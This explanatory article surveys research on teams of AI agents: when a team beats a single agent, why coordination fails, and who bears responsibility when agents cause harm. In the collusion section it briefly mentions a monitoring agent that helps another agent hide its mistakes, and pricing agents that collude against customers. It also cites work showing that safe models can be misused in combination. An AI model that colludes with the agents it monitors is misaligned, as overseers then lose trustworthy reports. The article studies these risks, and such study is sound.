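# AI agents acting together: new capabilities, coordination failures and who is responsible for the outcome

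## What are AI agents, agent teams and the kinds of responsibility at issue?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding what to do next and acting through software tools. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that share an environment and affect one another. It is a team if someone has given the agents a common goal. By early 2025, groups of agents already traded assets worth millions of dollars and recommended actions to commanders in battle, though such groups were still fairly rare (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

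A group of agents can sometimes do what none of its members could do alone. It can also cause harm even when every member works as its designers intended. It is then hard to decide who should be held responsible, because a software company, its customer, an employee and several programs may each have contributed to the harm.

### Agents and the ways of joining them

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) found that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of the steps. The narrower sense, in which an agent runs in a loop and uses tools, matters more for questions of harm because such an agent changes things outside the conversation.

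A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a request, for instance to search a mailbox or send a payment. The surrounding program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle formally. The model picks an action *a* = π(*h*), where *h* is the history of everything so far and π is the model's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation *o* = *E*(*a*). The program adds the action and the observation to the history, cutting it if it grows longer than the model can take in, and the model chooses again. A model that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as one agent, because all of this happens in a single loop.

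Users see more of the loop with some products than with others. Weber found that users typically confirm each step with products that vendors call copilots. Products sold as agents tend to plan and carry out many steps, and the user sees only the outcome.

Kim and colleagues compared four ways of joining agents:

- **Independent copies** work on the task separately, and a last step puts their answers together. In this experiment that step merely strung the answers together, without a vote or a comparison.
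- **A coordinator with subordinates** is the centralised form. One agent splits up the task, hands out the pieces, and checks and merges what comes back, often over several rounds.
- **Peers** have no head. Every agent can message every other, and they exchange arguments for several rounds in order to reach a consensus.
- **Mixtures** keep the coordinator but let some subordinates message one another directly.

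Combining agents adds overhead. A single agent keeps the whole history of the task in one memory, whereas agents in a group must compress their findings into messages and lose some information. Kim and colleagues put the overhead, relative to one agent, at 58% for independent copies, 263% for peers, 285% for a coordinator with subordinates and 515% for a mixed design.

Central control was the usual choice in 2025, according to Weber, and the coding agents of four major providers all use one main loop that delegates work to subordinate agents. Designers can also add agents that only check the other agents' work and block actions that break a rule.

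To learn whether a group of agents adds anything, researchers compare it with a single-agent baseline, in which the same model does the same task alone. The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same amount of computation, because five agents may beat one simply by doing five times as much work. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the lone agent proportionally more rounds.

### What a group can do and what it tends to do

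A capability is what an agent or group can do, and a tendency is what it does when it has the chance. An agent with access to a company's bank account can empty it, but we can't infer from its access how likely it is to do so. Safety testers therefore have to assess both capabilities and tendencies, for groups as well as single agents.

Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for new capabilities or goals that arise when systems that are harmless separately come together. Their main example is a termite colony, which can build a mound although no single termite can. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to something only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Ascribing the goal of building a mound helps to predict what the colony will do, but not what a single termite will do. Similarly, a set of moderation programs on a social network might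 together shift users' political views, although each program only raises engagement or filters out unwelcome posts.

That last case is hypothetical. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The demonstration they cited was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds structures without central direction.

An emergent capability, in the strict sense, is something a group can do that its best member could not do alone, even with the same total computation. If ten agents each read a hundred invoices an hour, together they read a thousand, but this is only the sum of their individual outputs, so it is not emergent. An emergent result can still be predictable. Hammond and colleagues describe how a system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals could form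 a cycle of trial and correction that designs dangerous compounds. None of the three could do this alone, but an engineer who connected them for that purpose would expect it. The shift in political views would be much harder to foresee. Whether people could have foreseen a group's behaviour matters a good deal in deciding whether to blame them for it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

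Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. For example, cars can drive safely if they all keep left or all keep right, but they will crash if half follow each convention. Agents have the same goal only if they succeed or fail together, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not share a goal. The most likely setting for miscoordination is one where a single principal (the person or organisation for whom an agent acts) sends out several agents to do a job.

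Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This includes wars, lawsuits and the gradual depletion of a shared fishing ground. One of their smaller examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. If everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

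Miscoordination and conflict are both coordination failures, which are bad joint outcomes caused by how the agents' actions combine rather than by one agent's lack of skill. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when they should not. The standard example is pricing programs that settle on high prices at customers' expense. Another is an agent that is supposed to monitor a second agent but instead helps it hide its mistakes.

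Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they stem from the agents' goals. Many failures fall outside these three types because they come from incompetence or from weaknesses that an attacker exploits. Hammond and colleagues treat these separately, among the factors that raise risk. Actual accidents can easily combine an ordinary mistake with a poor system for catching it.

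### The invoice example

Suppose three agents and an employee handle a business's bills. The first agent reads each invoice and records how much is owed and to whom. Either the second agent, which does the checking, or the employee must then approve the payment. The third agent sends the money as soon as one of them approves it.

The reading agent misreads a fraudulent invoice as genuine. The checking agent and the employee both release the payment, and $100,000 is lost.

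Four human roles are involved. The developer built the underlying model. The deployer put the agents into service and chose the rule that either release is enough. The user gave the agents the task of paying the bills. The employee is the supervisor, who watches or approves what the agents do. One person or company can hold several of these roles at once. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's regulator IMDA says that humans remain accountable for agents, which can now make payments, but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything they do becomes impractical at scale. Rules such as the deployer's are one way to work within that limit.

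Under the either-or rule, one release was enough to send the money, so neither the employee nor the checking agent could have prevented the loss by refusing alone. If the rule had required both releases, either of them could have stopped the payment. But both released it, so the money would still have been sent under the stricter rule, unless the employee would have checked more carefully knowing that a refusal could stop the payment.

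*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, cites three ways that assigning duties can go wrong: nobody has the duty, two parties have the same duty, or nobody has told the responsible party about it. The deployer's rule gives the same duty to two parties. The facts of the case do not show whether this made either of them less careful.

### Five senses of responsibility

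Being responsible for the lost $100,000 can mean at least five things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four: causing an outcome, having a duty attached to one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Others treat the duty to give an account as a separate, fifth sense.

**Causing the outcome.** Porter and colleagues count someone as a cause, though not necessarily the main one, if their contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the outcome. The misreading, the either-or rule, the checking agent's release and the third agent's transfer were together enough to lose the money, and without the checking agent's release the other three would not have been. The same holds if the employee's release replaces the checking agent's.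 Both releases were therefore causes, even though neither was indispensable. Neither would count as a cause under a cruder test based only on whether the loss would have happened anyway.

**Deserving blame.** Causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* points out that a small child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it, and so can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion there was no reason to expect.

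**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. A party can be liable without being morally to blame, and even without having caused the harm. *What's my role?* notes that the law may hold one party vicariously liable for what another did. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes.

**Accountability** is a duty to explain what happened and to face the consequences. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) ties it to an identifiable person or legal body that someone else is entitled to question. The paper also calls for records good enough to reconstruct the causes. If nobody logged the reading agent's inputs, the deployer may owe an explanation it cannot give.

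Being responsible for an outcome can mean **having the duty to prevent it**, which applies before anything has gone wrong. Van de Poel and colleagues class obligation as forward-looking, and blame, liability and accountability as backward-looking, according to a review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Porter and colleagues add that whoever holds a duty must be able to perform it. Their example of a duty that fails this test is expecting a person to take over a self-driving car in an instant.

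The five kinds of responsibility can each fall on a different party. The employee may have had the duty to check but still deserve no blame if the forgery was perfect. The deployer may owe an explanation even if it did nothing wrong.

Only some of these senses of responsibility apply to AI agents. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause an outcome and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable or deserve blame. They note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and that most philosophers do not regard them as moral agents. Philosophers' reasons include a lack of consciousness or understanding, but Porter and colleagues base their own case on the argument that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does.

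### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame. The control condition is that the person acted freely and had enough control over the action. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem blameworthy.

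John might need to be aware of four things: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and that he could do something else. Philosophers dispute most of the details. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, not that he did foresee it.

Ignorance does not always excuse someone, either. Suppose John works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Then he may be to blame for not knowing, and most philosophers think such ignorance does not fully excuse what he does because of it.

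Some accounts set out more conditions. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists moral agency, causation, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The longer list makes explicit two conditions that are implicit in the shorter one: the candidate for blame must be the kind of being that can be blamed, and it must have done something wrong.

In the invoice example, it is unclear whether anyone meets both conditions. The employee could have refused, but refusing would not have stopped the payment, and the employee did not know that the invoice was false, though a careful look might have shown it. The deployer had full control over the release rule but had never seen this invoice, so its responsibility depends largely on what it knew about how often the reading agent made mistakes. The developer shaped the model and may have known nothing about the rule. If none of them meets both conditions,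 there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to warrant blame although no one qualifies for it. If several do, someone still has to work out each one's share of responsibility.

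## How can a group of agents do what none of its members can?

A group of agents can do more than any of its members by making more attempts, by splitting a task into steps small enough to check, by specialising and sharing findings, or by pooling their different abilities and information. Some of these gains come only from extra computation, so one agent could match them by working longer. Even those gains matter for responsibility, because a developer who tests one agent may not learn what fifty copies of it can do.

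### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 45 attempts.

Making many attempts helps only if someone can pick out the successful one. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but nobody can check a business plan that way. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Almost half of the accepted answers will be wrong, and more attempts won't change that proportion. The attempts may also not be independent. If the model lacks knowledge the problem requires, the 45th attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

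One agent could make the 45 attempts in a row with the same chance of success and would only take longer, so this is not an emergent capability in the strict sense. But a tester who allows the model a single attempt will see a 5% success rate, while a user with 45 copies and a reliable check will get the answer nine times out of ten.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

Some long tasks fail if a single step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and practically no chance of completing a million. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving each step to several fresh agents and letting them vote.

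Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models that write out the whole solution alone usually manage five or six disks (at most 63 moves), and their success rate drops to zero beyond that.

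Voting on a step continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The lead then goes up or down by one with each vote, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a pound at a time, and the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If *p* = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 on a single vote, 99³ to 1 (about 970,000 to 1) when *k* = 3, and about 96 million to 1 when *k* = 4. The chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error is about 34% with *k* = 3 and about 99% with *k* = 4. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

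The steps have to be small, though. An agent that made 1,000 moves before each vote would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, so two votes would hardly ever both be correct. The whole task would then cost more than ten thousand times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

For the actual run they chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning, and set *k* = 3. The model's usual error rate was around one in a thousand. Each agent received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The surrounding program discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), because such answers tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly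 10% of the time. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step, but neither assumption holds exactly. Meyerson and colleagues found more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away suspicious answers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

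Voting makes an error more likely at any step where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If *p* is 0.3, the right answer wins about 7% of the time with *k* = 3 and 3% with *k* = 4, and a single such step among a million would ruin the result. This is a concern for teams built on a single model, because agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to make the same bad decisions, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In the invoice example, three copies of the reading agent might all accept the same convincing forgery, and their agreement would make the payment look safer than it was.

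The million-step run is close to an emergent capability in the strict sense, but Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the agents did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. They acknowledge that a lone agent that could write and run code would also finish easily, since a short program can solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out a very long plan by themselves. In preliminary experiments, agents voted on how to divide a problem as well as on the answers, and the researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers promising.

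### Specialisation and shared findings

Agents that choose their own work, unlike those in the Hanoi experiment, can divide a job among themselves and learn from one another. Anthropic tested whether this helps them find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents the same instructions and a virtual machine each, and set them to work on 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

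With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating agents therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. However, the independent agents had to look in the core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods needed about the same number of tokens per flaw.

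Much of the team's advantage therefore seems to have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might have wasted effort by searching the same places, which a shared forum helps to prevent. The experiment changed the freedom and the forum together, so it can't show which is true.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible would do better to run both. The cooperating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but its own result inside the core code doesn't yet show that.

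Larger teams also have more to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose. But total token use rose throughout, and tokens per agent may have fallen at first simply because the agents shared the work. The measure also leaves out the quality of the software, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

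### Combining different abilities and information

Agents may also differ in what they know or can do, and this can be dangerous. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing teams with single agents, proves that discussion can add information about the answer only if the agents start with different evidence. Agents with the same evidence may still reason better about it together, but one agent could also do that with more time to think.

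Agents that hold different evidence can learn more by discussing it, even if no single piece looks useful. Suppose three agents each see a different coin and must decide whether the total number of heads is odd. They need all three observations, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. Likewise, a checking agent that can see which bank account a supplier used last year might catch a forged invoice that any number of copies of the agent reading the invoice would miss.

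Groups of agents don't always make good use of the information their members hold. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent saw only part of the evidence for a choice among four options. Agents that debated did better than agents that voted without communicating, but worse than random guessing. They also did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, so the gain over the vote can't have come from sharing evidence.

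Mixing strong and weak models is different from mixing kinds of knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing test. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger members. In teams with a coordinator, strong subordinates mattered more than a strong coordinator.

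### Comparing a team with one agent

Many published comparisons set a team of agents against one answer from a single agent, which gives the team more computation. A team of five that debates for two rounds makes about ten calls to the model, and every agent must also read the other agents' messages. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, such a debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers from a single agent if the question is about as long as a typical answer.

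A debate should therefore be compared with a majority vote among separate answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked results from Choi and colleagues (2025), who had tested both on 14 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated and 67.0% for a single agent. The five voters were the same agents before they started to debate, so the debate used more computation and lowered the score.

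Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a team of agents beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote among several answers. In 53 of these cases, the team did not beat the stronger baseline. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines of this kind or baselines with the same budget as the team.

Two systems with "equal resources" may use the same number of tokens but differ in money spent, time taken, number of separate answers or calls to outside tools, and researchers can rarely match all of these. *PACE* therefore asks them to choose in advance which resources to match. To show that working as a team brings a gain, they must give the single agent at least as much of each chosen resource as the team, and to rule out a gain, they must give the single agent no more than the team.

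Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent should often outperform a team. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. Making *M* from *C* can lose information about *Y* but can't add any, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent could always write the team's messages itself and then choose an answer as the team would, so its best possible error rate can't be higher than the team's.

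Tran and Kiela tested this on models from three families, using questions that require several linked facts and giving single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. A single agent did best, or about as well as the best team, at every token budget except the smallest. At 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team structure, a debate, averaged 38.0%. At 100 tokens the debate did better (37.0% against 29.0%), but they discount this result because neither approach produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

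This argument assumes that the agent makes full use of its context, and real models often don't. They lose track of details in long texts and do worse when irrelevant material is included. If the context is long or noisy enough, a team that divides or filters it may do better than one agent that handles all of it. This fits the Hanoi result. A model makes mistakes when it has to write out a million moves in one go, and showing an agent only the current position removes the need to keep track of earlier moves.

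### Which tasks gain from a team

In the largest of these comparisons, Kim and colleagues tested single agents and their four team structures (independent copies, a coordinator with subordinates, peers, and mixtures). They ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and one of six sets of tasks. All had the same tools and prompts and matched amounts of computation.

The results varied greatly between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as +50%.

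| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | about +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | about −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | about −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixture) | −14.9% (independent) |
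| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixture) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and team structures, adding agents made almost no difference on average (−0.3%), but individual results included large gains and losses.

The records of what the agents did help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A lone agent had to do all this in sequence and made little progress on any of it. In the game Minecraft, by contrast, a lone agent looked up an object's recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. Teams split this work into jobs such as checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages.

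Coordination also leaves less computation for each piece of reasoning. A lone agent took about 7 turns per task and a mixed team about 44, though their budgets were supposed to be equal. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes too limited once a team has more than three or four members.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. *PACE* contains a simple model of how discussion can make good agents worse. Suppose that in each round of discussion an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Discussion then raises the group's accuracy if it starts below 75% and lowers it if it starts above, because above 75% more agents switch from right to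 wrong than from wrong to right.

The 45% mark is a rough guide. It correctly indicated whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of models and software tasks. But in the office tasks, a team of peers did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%, and in the command-line tasks, a team with a coordinator did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4%. Because results on the same set of tasks are related, Kim and colleagues treat the statistical term behind the threshold as a pattern and not a confirmed effect.

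Kim and colleagues report that independent copies of an agent amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how much more often teams failed. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, teams with a coordinator 54% and independent copies 63%. A coordinator that checks its subordinates' work may well catch mistakes, but the effect on final results was much smaller than the amplification figures suggest. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance after Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams.

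They combined all these factors in a formula to help engineers choose a structure. The formula explained about 37% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.373) on results they had held back. A simpler formula using only the strength of the model and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added little. The full formula identified the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back, but it was much worse at predicting actual scores on unfamiliar kinds of task.

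The strongest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026. With better models, single agents will score above 45% on more of today's tasks, which should make teams less useful for them. But people will also give agents harder tasks that a single agent still does badly.

### Testing for coordination itself

Comparing scores can show that a team does better without showing whether its members coordinate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test for coordination that uses a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing. If they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the total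 swings past the target, so they do better when some change their numbers and others keep theirs the same.

The test looks for information that is in the group as a whole but not in its members taken separately, as with the three coins. Let *V* be the group's current error, *V′* its error in the next round and *X*ᵢ the guess of agent *i*. Riedl calculates

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V′*) − Σ *I*(*X*ᵢ; *V′*).

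The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts better than the agents' guesses do when their contributions are added together. A negative *S* is inconclusive, because the second term counts the same information more than once when the agents' guesses overlap. Riedl therefore also tested pairs and triplets of agents.

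These measures tend to be too high when there are few rounds, so Riedl compared the scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke any coordination between them. If a score stays just as high after the second shuffle, it can't be evidence that the agents were responding together to a common situation.

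Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts: the rules alone, the rules plus a personality, and the rules plus a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The pooled results showed signs of emergence under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the main test at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for emergence depends on pooling the groups and on corrected estimates for the whole sample.

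The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. Triplets of agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only with that prompt, and the agents also settled into more distinct roles. But the prompt made no significant difference to how often groups found the number. Groups did better when their members both contributed different information and acted in line with the common goal, but neither was enough alone.

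*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for anyone who claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. But these tests can't establish an emergent capability in the strict sense, and Riedl says the study does not try to show that a team beats a lone agent. In this game a team probably wouldn't, because one agent could find the number by repeatedly halving the range, while each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%.

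### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 a much larger team, with around 10,000 agents working at once, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

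OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave the groups different versions of several open problems. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that such a fluid's flow can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups.

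The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

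The team certainly saved time. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent at the same pace would have needed about a hundred years. It's much harder to say whether the messages between agents helped, or whether 10,000 separate attempts would have been enough. Repeated attempts work well on this kind of problem because a computer can check a proof. The transfer of the Euler result and the exchange of ideas between groups suggest that shared findings mattered too, but OpenAI's staff arranged both, and also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

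OpenAI reported no comparison with a single agent, or with agents that had the same budget but couldn't communicate. The approach also didn't have to come from a large team, since Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using a similar method. OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the agents' proof.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Expert mathematicians took part, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was already public, so neither result is a controlled comparison with OpenAI's team. A fair test would run the same model twice on a problem of this kind, with the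 same 130 billion tokens each time, and let the agents exchange messages in only one of the runs.

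## Why do agents with a shared goal fail to coordinate?

Agents with the same goal can still fail as a group by not sharing decisive facts, misjudging what their partners are doing, all making the same choice at once, or producing work that doesn't fit together. These failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. Newer models have largely overcome some of them, but copies of one model still tend to make similar choices.

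### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists the types of failure found in records of AI agents working in teams. Six experts studied 150 records, grouped similar failures without using preset categories, and revised the definitions until people who labelled the same records separately mostly agreed. Agreement reached 0.88 on the measure κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of labels on which two people agree, *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, and a κ of 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to 1,642 records.

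| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Design of the system | Ignoring the task's requirements; stepping outside a role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier conversation; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking when something is unclear; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
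| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking little or nothing; checking wrongly |

Agents most often failed by repeating finished steps, and next most often by acting against their own reasoning. A lone agent can do both, so the list covers more than coordination failures. Failures in checking matter especially in teams because they let one agent's mistake reach the others. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this effect as error amplification.

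Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input each made up less than 2% of the failures. These figures may be too low, since someone reading a record can easily miss a fact that no agent mentioned. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents also shared a coordinator and a workspace, and it presents a separate list of failure types for agents that each have private information. Some of the original 14 types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise among those agents, while others become more severe.

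### Facts that stay with one agent

Psychologists study unshared information with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that would reveal the right one are scattered among members who don't know which facts the others lack.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

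- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because its driveway is still open, but none of the private facts looks decisive alone.

In a discussion, facts that every agent knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one agent knows. Suppose each of four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. The probability that at least one of them mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, but a fact known to only one agent comes up just 30% of the time. If there are four such private facts, the chance that all of them come up is less than 1%. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that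 human groups also talk more about what everyone knows and often miss the right answer.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks of this kind. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. To find out whether the groups failed to share the facts or to use them, the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them.

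Requiring agents to share information through a short procedure worked better than just telling them to share it. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share everything were right 46.7% of the time. The procedure raised accuracy to 80% on the 18 tasks. Each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting.

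Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. Some of this difference is expected if every agent holds a necessary fact, because a larger group is less likely to share them all. If each agent discloses its fact 80% of the time, all the facts are disclosed in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven.

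Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have been right half the time, so the evidence all members shared misled most of these groups.

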